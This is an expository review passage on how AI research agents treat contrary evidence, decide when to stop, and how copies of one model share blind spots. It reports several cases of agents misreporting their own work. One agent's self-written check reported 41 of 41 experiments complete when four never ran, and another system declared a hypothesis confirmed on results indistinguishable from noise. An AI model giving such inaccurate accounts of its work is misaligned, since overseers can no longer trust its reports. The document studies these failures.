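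*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PiEvo on DiscoverPhysics, a set of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.5 as the language model, PiEvo solved 9.1% of the worlds on the first attempt, compared with 7.3% for a plain agent, but its predictions were less accurate than the plain agent's. The paper's own system, EvoSCM, solved 56.4%. These results may understate what PiEvo can do, because its developers built it to find good outcomes and the developers of a competing system ran the comparison.

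EvoSCM chooses experiments on which its theories disagree, so its success is also evidence that the blind spot can be overcome. It records a prediction from each theory before every experiment, looks for patterns in the failed predictions, and can then add a hidden variable or a new causal link. Once one theory has such an addition, the others disagree with it, and the next experiment can test the difference. However, this process can start only if an earlier experiment happens to produce a failed prediction.

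### Looking for what the findings have in common

DiscoPER searches existing datasets for patterns and reviews its own record for omissions. In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) gave it photographs and records of plants, animals and fungi from the website iNaturalist, but no research question. DiscoPER proposes one hypothesis at a time and writes a program to test it. It accepts the hypothesis only if the pattern is large enough and statistically significant in both the main data and data it has held back. After every five hypotheses, a language model reviews all those accepted and rejected so far and suggests what to try next.

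In one run, the review found that the hemisphere affected all of DiscoPER's claims about seasons. It recommended separating the northern and southern hemispheres before testing more of them. The software identified a factor missing from a whole group of its findings, even though no single finding showed an anomaly.

The reviews improved results modestly. DiscoPER recovered 8 of 9 patterns known from the ecological literature with the reviews and 7 without them. In a larger dataset, it recovered 8 of 12 with the reviews and 6 without them. Without the reviews, 92% of its hypotheses stated only that one group had a higher value than another. The reviews reduced this to 69%, but only 2% of the hypotheses involved an interaction between factors.

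Since the language model had probably read about these patterns, the researchers also reversed five of them in the data. For example, they moved most of the fungi from autumn to spring. The model kept proposing ideas from its general knowledge, but most failed the tests, and the accepted findings matched the altered data.

DiscoPER runs no new experiments, so it can't seek out conditions where its findings would fail. If a pattern arises because people take more photographs in good weather, the held-back data will contain the same bias. A review of the findings can suggest this explanation but can't test it. The hemisphere was also easy to derive from the latitudes in DiscoPER's records.

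### Outside the benchmark

How much scientists can trust a system like Ma's depends on how often the true mechanism lies outside its grammar, which they don't know in real research. In tests, the system endorsed the correct mechanism in 89.5% of the problems its grammar covers and a wrong one in 5.5% of those it doesn't. If those rates hold and half of all problems lie outside the grammar, about 6% of the models it endorses will be wrong because the grammar lacks the true mechanism. If nine in ten problems lie outside it, the figure rises to about 36%.

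Before experimenting on people, developers can run closure tests, which check whether a system recovers known models from simulated data. *auto-psych* studies why some sequences of coin tosses look less random than others that are equally probable. For example, HTHTHTHT looks less random than HTTHHHTH. The system first recovered known models from simulated participants and then ran chains of experiments on people. But closure tests cover only the kinds of model their developers thought of.

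The same difficulty affects the 88% detection rate. Ma and colleagues chose both the grammar and the mechanisms they left out of it, and the permitted experiments could reveal the effects of those mechanisms. On two collections of equations from other researchers, their system recovered 70% and 73% of the missing structures, which was less than in their own environments but about 13 points better than the closest competitor. It also solved 42 of 55 trials in DiscoverPhysics, compared with 34 for the competitor, although five of the eight extra successes came from one world. Neither method ever solved the world with extra dimensions.

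The method also works only if a system can be pushed into unfamiliar conditions. A simulated input can easily go 2.6 times beyond its previous range, but a patient's dose often can't. Kelvin could not experiment on the Earth's deep interior. Ma's team acknowledge that expensive or irreversible experiments will require further work.

Faulty instruments can lead the system to reject a correct theory, because the 5% limit on false rejections holds only if the class describes the measurement errors correctly as well as the mechanism. Suppose a drug has the same effect on men and women, but the clinic measures men with one device and women with another, and the two devices' readings differ by $0.2\sigma$. With equal numbers of men and women, $J$ is 0.005, so the system would reject the correct theory after about 740 patients. A discrepancy one-tenth as large as before takes 100 times as many measurements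 to detect, but a laboratory that runs day and night can collect them. The rejection would be justified, since the description of the measurements is wrong, but the system might then add a biological difference that doesn't exist.

Ma's grammar can represent some instrument errors, because one type of edit changes how measurements relate to the underlying state. This type was the hardest to recover, with a recovery rate of 82%. In the OPERA experiment, such an edit could have represented the fixed timing error, while another could have let neutrinos travel faster than light. The two edits would have led to different predictions at other distances, because the time gained from a higher speed grows with distance and a fixed timing error doesn't. OPERA measured neutrinos over only one distance, and its physicists found the fault by checking their equipment.

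## How current research agents treat contrary evidence and decide to stop

An experiment can expose a missing mechanism only if the system revises its theory when the result contradicts it. The system that Ma and colleagues built uses a formula to determine whether to revise. Most research agents have no such rule. A language model reads the result and writes the next step, which may not take the result into account.

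### Results that agents collect but do not use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents combined three base models (the trained language models inside the agents) with two scaffolds (the programs that prompt a model, give it tools and keep its records). The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as which metal ions a solution contained.

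For a sample of runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and linked the steps that depended on one another. The team then searched these diagrams for good and bad patterns:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
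| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| Several independent tests bore on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which agents ignored at least one result, not the share of evidence they ignored. The 71% can include runs in which the first hypothesis was right and there was nothing to revise. Agents left results unused most often in routine procedures (82%), where a result may not matter much, but the figure was still 60% in tasks that required them to test hypotheses.

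Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, did the labelling. On a sample of 25 runs, it agreed with human experts 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. A bigger limitation is that much stronger models have since replaced all three.

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, found a similar problem in seven models, some of them newer, and traced it to a particular step. They simulated organisms with 20 genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits. It then had to name the fault and propose a change that would make the organism healthy. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 medium-difficulty organisms but identified the fault in only 11. It could restore an organism without identifying the fault because changing a different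 gene can compensate for the faulty one.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. In organisms where an experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, they ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but they named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. In one session, three experiments contradicted an agent's hypothesis that a particular gene was at fault, but the agent blamed that gene anyway 14 experiments later.

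To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records. When the models also received the two competing faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, they chose correctly 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, they chose correctly 51–74% of the time. They could find and interpret a decisive result, but they often could not work out what a rival explanation predicted. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that trained scientists habitually ask what the evidence would look like if they were wrong, and that agents don't reliably ask this.

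Most models also made the opposite mistake when two explanations predicted results that differed by less than the measurement noise. They usually picked the explanation closer to the measured result instead of concluding that the experiment could not distinguish between them. Revising beliefs more often would therefore not necessarily make a system reason better.

Agents also rarely look for evidence that could prove them wrong. In Gogleva's organisms, 24.1% of the agents' experiments could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2% of experiments chosen at random. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tests for this bias with a puzzle adapted from psychology, in which the agent proposes sets of three items to discover a hidden rule. An agent that tries only sets that fit its guess may never learn that the real rule is broader. Training reduced the bias, and the improvement carried over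 to a different kind of puzzle.

Background knowledge can also outweigh the data. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked agents 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, then edited the data to support a different answer. Agents running on Claude models, including Opus 5.5, followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. A biologist might reasonably distrust a dataset that contradicts well-established facts, but most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. On ten questions about particular genes, replacing the gene names with meaningless labels raised the share of runs that followed the edited data from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the evidence, but apparently gave more weight to what they had learned in training. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to notice gaps in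 accepted theories, because its training text repeats those theories most.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 usually named the missing physics in the heated-plate experiments by Weston and colleagues, so the newest models can do much better on at least some tasks.

### Keeping a record of hypotheses and conflicts

If agents lose track of contrary evidence, a scaffold could track it for them. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) first classified the failures of a plain agent that used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of these failures, the agent recognized that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In the others, it made claims its data did not support, searched too narrowly or wrote faulty code.

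The EpiCompass scaffold stores hypotheses in a tree. Each hypothesis is a small program, so after every experiment the scaffold can run all of them on all the data so far and mark which results support or contradict each one. The language model then divides its belief among the hypotheses and receives a summary of the unresolved conflicts and gaps. It proposes four new hypotheses at a time and keeps the most promising. When the agent first submits an answer, it must review the whole tree. It can then revise the answer, confirm it or run more experiments.

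Yu and colleagues tested this on NewtonBench, where agents must recover altered versions of physical laws. With the record, the share of all runs in which the agent failed to revise fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, and the share with unsupported claims fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. The share in which the agent searched too narrowly fell only slightly, from 16.9% to 14.8%. The record helped agents assess their existing hypotheses more fairly but did much less to help them find new ones.

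*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a system with stricter rules, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability, which it can change only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can call a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. The agent's tasks were to determine which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave a textbook explanation a probability of 50%, then lowered it to 14% after testing the explanation.

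An ordinary planning agent with the same model made no explicit belief updates in three runs, and 83% of its classified steps were tests. But the agent had no registry in which to record its beliefs, so evidence may have affected them in ways nobody could trace.

Even with the registry, every hypothesis that the agent initially rated above 70% ended up marked as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent either reserved high probabilities for hypotheses that deserved them or did not test those hypotheses severely enough. The second explanation is plausible, because the agent judged for itself whether its evidence was good enough to count. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones also started at 81% on average, already just above the threshold for support.

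A case in *Position* (2026) shows that an agent can apply its standards of evidence unevenly. Researchers had planted a false claim about electrons in a particle-physics task, and the agent rejected it based on the evidence. The agent then chose a method for telling particles apart and defended it with three claims that the results in its own tables refuted.

### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures. In their statistical model of task success, the base model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for only 1.5%. Yet EpiCompass is a scaffold, and it raised accuracy on NewtonBench considerably:

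| Base model | Plain agent | With EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% |

The two findings are compatible. The two scaffolds in the earlier study differed mainly in format. In one, the model wrote its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and in the other, it made the requests in a structured form. Neither kept a register of hypotheses. The share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on how much they differ, so two such similar scaffolds were bound to explain little. The 1.5% is also a share of the variance in task success, not in how agents treat evidence. All the labelled runs used the same scaffold, so we cannot tell from the figures on ignored evidence whether a different one would have helped.

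The base model matters more than EpiCompass, even in Yu's results. With the plain agent, the best and worst models are 29 points apart, while EpiCompass adds between 6 and 15 points. Takahara and Mizoguchi likewise found that weaker models made poor use of the registry. GPT-5.5 proposed about 15 hypotheses per run and either reached a verdict on each one or explicitly shelved it. GPT-4.1 proposed about four, and in one run it abandoned every hypothesis without attaching any of its results as evidence.

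Ríos-García's team has a stronger argument against relying on scaffolds. They started some agents partway through a task, giving them the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped with routine procedures, but on harder tasks that required inference or strategic search, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. However, the experiment supplied another agent's reasoning, whereas EpiCompass supplies a procedure for comparing hypotheses with data. EpiCompass runs each hypothesis as code, which produces the predictions that Gogleva's models had great difficulty deriving. That may be why it helps, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the method is limited to theories that someone has already turned into a working model, so an agent that suspected solid rock could flow would first have to write a simulation of it.

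A small change to an agent's tools can affect how it experiments. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), a budget 125 times larger raised the share of problems an agent solved exactly from 17% to 78%, but the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of its attempts. When the researchers instead limited how much data each request could return, the share of attempts with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and exact solutions rose from 21% to 64%.

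### Settling early

An agent may settle on an approach long before it reports a conclusion. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) reports a search for signs of this inside an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, as it searched documents to answer 100 questions. The researchers ran each question about ten times and compared the model's internal activity across runs. The more similar the activity was by the fourth step, the less the complete runs tended to vary in length (correlation −0.35).

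Much of this association arose because the runs had retrieved the same text. It disappeared when Mehta and Datta controlled for the full text, and it was absent on the harder half of the questions. Their comparison of separate runs could show that the agent had settled. It could not show that this happened too soon, because they never observed an individual run rejecting evidence that should have changed its course.

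The result is more useful as a warning against trusting an answer because repeated runs agree on it. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions that the agent usually answered correctly and 0.93 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference small enough to be chance. A research system that reaches the same conclusion in ten repeated investigations has a stable process, but the conclusion may still be wrong. Telling the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy made its runs more uniform than neutral text of the same length did, but it didn't make the answers more accurate.

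### What makes a run end

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on time or money. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) distinguishes completing a research pipeline from answering the scientific question, and reaching the limit doesn't show that the system has done either. Other rules rely on some sign that further work is unnecessary.

One such sign is a plateau. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) treats a search as converged when its best candidate has not improved by a set amount within a set share of the budget. The researchers chose that share by looking at graphs of their runs, and they recommend that experts set it beforehand. But a search also plateaus when it has exhausted a hypothesis space that lacks the right theory. For example, a program that found Kepler's third law would stop improving almost at once.

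A system could also stop when it no longer finds surprising results, but this works only if it learns from earlier ones. AutoDiscovery looks for surprising findings, meaning those that change a language model's beliefs. It originally took each starting belief from the unchanged model, without accounting for earlier findings. When Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues showed the model the most relevant earlier findings first, the number of surprises fell by about 37% (*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, 2026). A system that doesn't update its beliefs can therefore also continue too long, because it keeps counting consequences of earlier findings as surprises.

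*ODSA* (2026) describes a system that normally stops when a second language model, the verifier, cannot refute the proposed answer. If the verifier disputes the answer, the system gets a full new budget for further work. This is a sensible way to act on objections, although the verifier may miss the same errors as the model that proposed the answer. The system accepts the last permitted proposal without checking it, so that an overly critical verifier cannot prolong the work forever. Readers would therefore need to know whether the final answer had passed the verifier's check or been accepted without one.

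Many agents decide for themselves when to stop. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave each run 24 hours and kept prompting the agent to continue, but ended the run if the agent used no tools for three rounds in a row. No run used the full 24 hours. *Agon* (2026), a report on a large automated research system, lists ways such decisions go wrong. The system treated a quick five-episode trial as a finished result, and it reported a hypothesis as confirmed when the results were indistinguishable from noise.

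*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested the decision to stop on newer models. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up projects to their own papers and set conditions for success. Nine agents worked on each project with no time limit. If an agent ended its session without judging its work complete, the researchers restarted it, up to five times. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and only one, by GPT-6 Astra, included everything the scientists had required. Of the submissions, 128 lacked adequate files or records, and 83 also missed the scientific targets.

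Lee's team examined 64 runs in detail and found that the agents checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings, but its schedule included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all experiments had finished, but the program checked only those on the schedule. It reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run. A system that compares only the theories on its list makes the same kind of mistake.

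In 34 of the 64 runs, agents recognized that they had not met a requirement and reported the shortfall instead of trying to fix it. Readers at least learn that the work is unfinished, which is better than a false claim of success.

More time does not seem to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues found no sign that an agent's longer runs were better than its shorter ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each of two projects. They completed the engineering but made no substantial progress on the research questions. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), which introduced the simulated worlds, reports that the model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. That model also benefited less from extra rounds of experiments, perhaps because it fitted the new data without revising its explanation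 of how the world worked.

### Albert's incomplete theories

ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an agent called Albert to find every law of an invented world. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert as a team of language-model roles. An Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses among them, and a Technician carries out the choice. The Director can end the run if it judges the theory complete; otherwise, it must submit its best theory after 24 hours.

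ARIA tested Albert in five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. GPT-5.5 found all five laws in the chemistry world and all but one in the world of causal relationships. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every law in the causal world but only two in the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five. Some laws were not found by any model ARIA tried.

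Albert often submitted incomplete theories, but we can't tell from these numbers whether it believed they were complete. ARIA does not report how many runs ended because the Director chose to stop and how many reached the time limit, which would be very different failures. ARIA also counted only the best of three runs in each world, so the results leave out any run that stopped early with a less complete theory. Both models are now well behind the best available.

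The scoring gave Albert no reason to be careful about its laws or its decision to stop. Albert earned credit for each correct law and lost nothing for a wrong one, so a guess could raise its score but never lower it. If each wrong law lost it a point, guessing would be worthwhile only when the guess was more likely right than wrong.

To reward an accurate "unfinished", ARIA could also ask for the probability $p$ that the submitted theory is complete and impose the penalty

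$$(p - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the theory is complete and 0 if it is not. GPT-5.5's best runs were complete in one world out of five. If it had always claimed to be certain that it was finished, its average penalty would have been 0.8. Always answering "unfinished", with $p = 0$, would have cost 0.2, and always answering 20% would have cost 0.16. Only an agent that could tell the chemistry world from the other four would have brought the penalty close to zero, so a blanket warning would not earn the best score.

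Agents do report that the evidence is insufficient when they are given that option. When Zhang and Li deleted the evidence for an answer, the Claude agents often noticed but chose the expected answer anyway, and the benchmark gave them 77% of the credit. Adding the choice "the provided data are insufficient" cut that credit by more than half without reducing accuracy on the unedited data. The added choice did not help when the data supported a different answer.

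$c$ is known in ARIA because ARIA generates the laws itself. Ma's team could likewise score their system's reports of an insufficient library. In a real field nobody knows $c$, so scientists would have to judge an agent's claim to be finished by its record in invented worlds. Those worlds may be easier or harder to exhaust than the real one.

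## Independent groups and competing theories

A question stays open after one researcher stops working on it if others continue. Perlmutter's first seven supernovae suggested a universe without a cosmological constant, but Riess's team was collecting its own supernovae, and the 1998 finding that the universe's expansion is accelerating was easier to believe because two rival teams had reached it. A laboratory can now run hundreds of agents on one question. Whether they keep it from being settled too early, as rival teams do, depends on how much the agents differ from one another.

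### Keeping more than one theory alive

In 1890 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin warned that scientists who think of an explanation soon feel a parent's affection for it and begin to look for facts that support it. He recommended listing every reasonable explanation before favouring any, then developing them side by side, which he called the method of multiple working hypotheses. Chamberlin thought this would also guard against incomplete explanations. Different geologists had attributed the basins of the Great Lakes to rivers, glaciers or movements of the Earth's crust, and he thought all three had contributed. Someone who set out to prove the glacier theory could have found plenty of evidence for it and stopped without considering the other two causes.

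In 1899 Chamberlin objected to Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, arguing that rigorous mathematics could distract people from doubtful premises. He questioned whether the Earth had ever been molten and suggested that atoms might contain enormous stores of energy, which turned out to be the source of the Sun's heat.

A scientist with limited time still has to favour some theory, so the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a whole community should divide its work. *Research Motivations and the Division of Cognitive Labor* quotes an imaginary episode from his paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). At noon on April 23, 1787, an experiment by Lavoisier lowers support for the phlogiston theory to 0.49 and raises support for his own theory to 0.51. All rational chemists change sides as soon as they hear the news. Each has chosen the better-supported theory, but nobody is left to work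 on the other, which is almost as likely to be true.

A simple calculation shows the cost. Suppose that one of two theories is right, and that a group working on the right one has a 30% chance of establishing it. If $k$ of ten groups work on the likelier theory, which has probability $p$, the chance that at least one group succeeds is

$$p\,(1-0.7^{k}) + (1-p)\,(1-0.7^{10-k})$$

| Groups on each theory | Theories at 51% and 49% | Theories at 90% and 10% |
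|---|---|---|
| Ten and none | 50% | 87% |
| Eight and two | 73% | 90% |
| Five and five | 83% | 83% |

Two of the ten groups should work on a theory even if it has only a 10% chance of being right, because a ninth or tenth group would add little to the work of the first eight on the more likely theory.

Kitcher showed that scientists may spread out like this without instructions if they consider what others are doing. When all ten groups pursue the 51% theory, each has about a 5% chance of getting the credit. A group that switches to the other theory has a 15% chance. Someone who runs a population of agents could assign them to different theories.

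### When everyone sees every result

Groups that start with different theories may not keep them for long if they share their results. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example of four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses the treatment that seems more likely to be better, so only two of them, C and D, test the new one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get disappointing results, of a kind that has a 40% chance of occurring if it is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

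For someone who sees both results, the odds that the new treatment is better shrink by a factor of $(0.4/0.6)^2$, or 4/9. The table shows how probable each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better:

| Researcher | At the start | After seeing only their own results | After seeing everyone's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
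| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If they share everything, all four drop below 50% and go back to the old treatment. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so no further evidence can correct the mistake. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have kept testing and might have found that the new treatment was better. The chance of two disappointing results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal:

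1. Each agent starts with a random belief about whether the new option is better.
2. It tries the option it favours a fixed number of times.
3. It updates its belief using its own results and those of the agents it is connected to.
4. The simulation ends when everyone has chosen the old option, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Agents arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, settled on the better option more often than agents who saw everyone's results, but they took much longer. In the fully connected groups, a run of unlucky results reached everyone at once. When the new option did worse than expected in a round, about four times as many agents changed their choice in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

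*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sparse networks have an advantage only on hard problems. Zollman had set the two options' success rates at 50% and 50.1%. With ten agents who each made 1,000 trials a round, the ring network's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 agents, the fully connected network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring found it in every run but took 1,977 rounds.

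The advantage is therefore greatest when groups are small, data are scarce and the theories are hard to tell apart. An automated system that runs simulations needing little compute can usually avoid these conditions by collecting more data, but a system that studies patients or telescope images often cannot. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding data. Agents can share everything if some of them persist in testing the less promising option, or if the community requires more evidence before it abandons a theory.

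In a later survey, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) agrees that diversity helps mainly with difficult problems. Several experiments with people also found that limiting what participants saw could improve a group's search by keeping its members from all trying the same things. But preserving disagreement delays consensus, and some ways of doing it can split a community into hostile camps. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn that it does harm when scientists are slow to agree on a successful theory.

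The model also leaves out the hardest case, in which no one has thought of the better theory yet. Its agents have the better treatment as one of their two options from the start, so they only have to avoid giving it up. Sparse connections might have helped Perry's idea after 1895, when it was in print and physicists ignored it, but they could not have produced the idea in 1862.

### Two detectors at one collider

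ATLAS and CMS are two particle detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (this ATLAS is unrelated to the discovery software of the same name). Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe how separate collaborations run the detectors, analyze data in parallel and keep unpublished results from each other, so that each can check the other. If one team finds a particle, the other cannot adjust its analysis to match. In July 2012, both announced the particle now known as the Higgs boson, and their estimates of its mass differed by less than 1%.

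ATLAS and CMS have different designs, so a fault in one detector is unlikely to appear in the other. Having two detectors protects less well against chance. When ATLAS saw an excess of photon pairs in 2015, CMS had a weaker excess near the same energy, and both faded as the teams collected more data. A second detector offers no protection against an error that both teams share. Both study collisions from the same machine, and both need calculations of the proton's internal structure, which physicists derive by fitting formulas to data from earlier experiments. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that if those fits rest on poor assumptions, the stated uncertainty may be too small. ATLAS and CMS could then agree on a wrong result.

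A second group can thus catch an error only if its work is independent in the part where the error lies. When OPERA's neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, ICARUS, another detector in the same underground laboratory, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found no such effect. ICARUS could catch the error because it shared OPERA's beam but not the loose cable that caused it.

### Many copies of one model

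A hundred agents that run on one language model share far more than a beam. The base model strongly affects how an agent behaves, so they may all overlook the same possibilities. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of missing a certain kind of mechanism. If agents missed mechanisms independently, all of them would do so with probability $0.3^n$, where $n$ is the number of agents. Now suppose that 20% of mechanisms never occur to the base model at all, and that each copy has a 12.5% chance of missing any other. One agent still misses 30%, but the chance that all $n$ copies miss is

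$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^{\,n}$$

| Agents | All miss, if independent | All miss, if copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 20% |

After the first few copies, adding more makes almost no difference, so a failed search by a hundred copies is hardly better evidence that no alternative exists than a failed search by five. But replacing one of the hundred with an agent whose oversights are unrelated to the others' would reduce the 20% to 6%.

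Copies help against bad luck if they collect separate data, and they can even reveal that a theory is missing. Two programs that each toss the fair coin 10,000 times, with only the 40% and 60% theories to choose from, often assign almost all their probability to opposite theories, and anyone who compares their reports can see that something is wrong. If they pool their tosses, they produce only one report, which in about 94% of cases gives a wrong theory more than 99% probability. Agents that read one another's logs lose some of this protection. Even separate data do not help if all the theories err in the same direction, because the programs then agree.

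Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed.

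Models' answers also overlap on open-ended tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. A metaphor is not a scientific theory, and both studies used models that are now old, but the results still give a reason to measure how much agents' ideas overlap before counting the agents as independent.

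In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta suggests using agents to study how science is organized. Researchers could run populations of agents that differ only in group size, hierarchy or communication, which is impossible with human institutes. This would test Zollman's conclusions on something closer to real research, although results from agents that share one base model might not apply to people.

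### AI tools and the range of topics

The largest study of how AI affects the variety of research concerns human scientists who use AI as a tool, not autonomous systems. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its labels against those of human experts. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

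Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. AI users who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years sooner. To measure variety, Hao and colleagues used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how wide an area each sample covered. The typical area was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

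The study also found 22% less engagement between scientists in AI research. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities* describes "lonely crowds", in which many papers cite the same popular work but interact little with one another. In Zollman's model, a lack of contact helps because it keeps people working on different options, but the scientists in this study had less contact and still converged on similar problems.

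The most likely reason is the supply of data. Hao and colleagues found that researchers' use of AI on a topic was related to how much data was available, but hardly at all to the topic's funding or earlier impact. Topics with plenty of data are usually ones that scientists already know how to measure, and the measurements reflect existing theories. Djajadikerta gives the example of William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them on low ground. Farr blamed bad air collecting there, but low districts were also closer to the polluted Thames. Software trained on his records could have predicted which areas the next outbreak would hit hardest, but the records contained no data on microbes in the water.

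The 4.63% figure compares samples of AI papers with samples of other papers, so it does not mean that science as a whole now covers 4.63% fewer topics. Papers that use machine learning also share technical vocabulary, which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ. Most of the evidence comes from older methods, and Hao and colleagues call their results on language models preliminary.

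*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Research that adopted AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact, and work that creatively adapted AI to a field scored especially high on both. The two studies can both be right, because a hundred papers might each contain something new and still all be about protein structures. For premature closure, how widely the papers range as a group matters more than how novel each one is, since novel work on one theory does not develop a neglected rival.

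### Systems that rank ideas

AI can also narrow research by recommending what to study. One system, SciMuse, used a language model to generate research ideas, and 110 research group leaders rated 4,400 of them. Nearly a quarter scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest. The developers then trained programs to predict the ratings, so that they could rank future ideas without asking experts.

Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, doubts that such predictions show which ideas are worth pursuing. Whether scientists will connect two concepts depends partly on funding, fashion and who knows whom, and a program that predicts the connection accurately has to learn those influences too. The fact that scientists will probably study an idea therefore doesn't show that they should.

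The problem gets worse once people follow the recommendations. A prediction that a topic will become popular can make it popular, so its accuracy no longer shows that the program's assessment of the topic was sound. Khosrowi points out that nobody can easily observe what scientists would have studied without the program. The program might have led them to valuable ideas they would have missed, which he calls expansion, or drawn them away from valuable ideas that only people would have had, which he calls foreclosure. If a few systems dominated, many groups could also receive much the same advice.

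Khosrowi argues that this could happen but does not measure it. He also describes a system designed to do the opposite. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans (a co-author of the *Nature* study) built a program that can use data on which researchers have worked on what, and with whom, to suggest promising hypotheses that people in the field are unlikely to reach on their own. To keep a ranking from favouring popular ideas, its designers have to choose another goal.

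When an autonomous system dismisses a theory too early, the mistake could be harder to notice. Human scientists can ignore a ranking, and some will do so just to avoid competition. But a system that runs only the experiments its own ranking puts first will never collect the results that might show it ranked a theory too low.

### Paying for neglected theories

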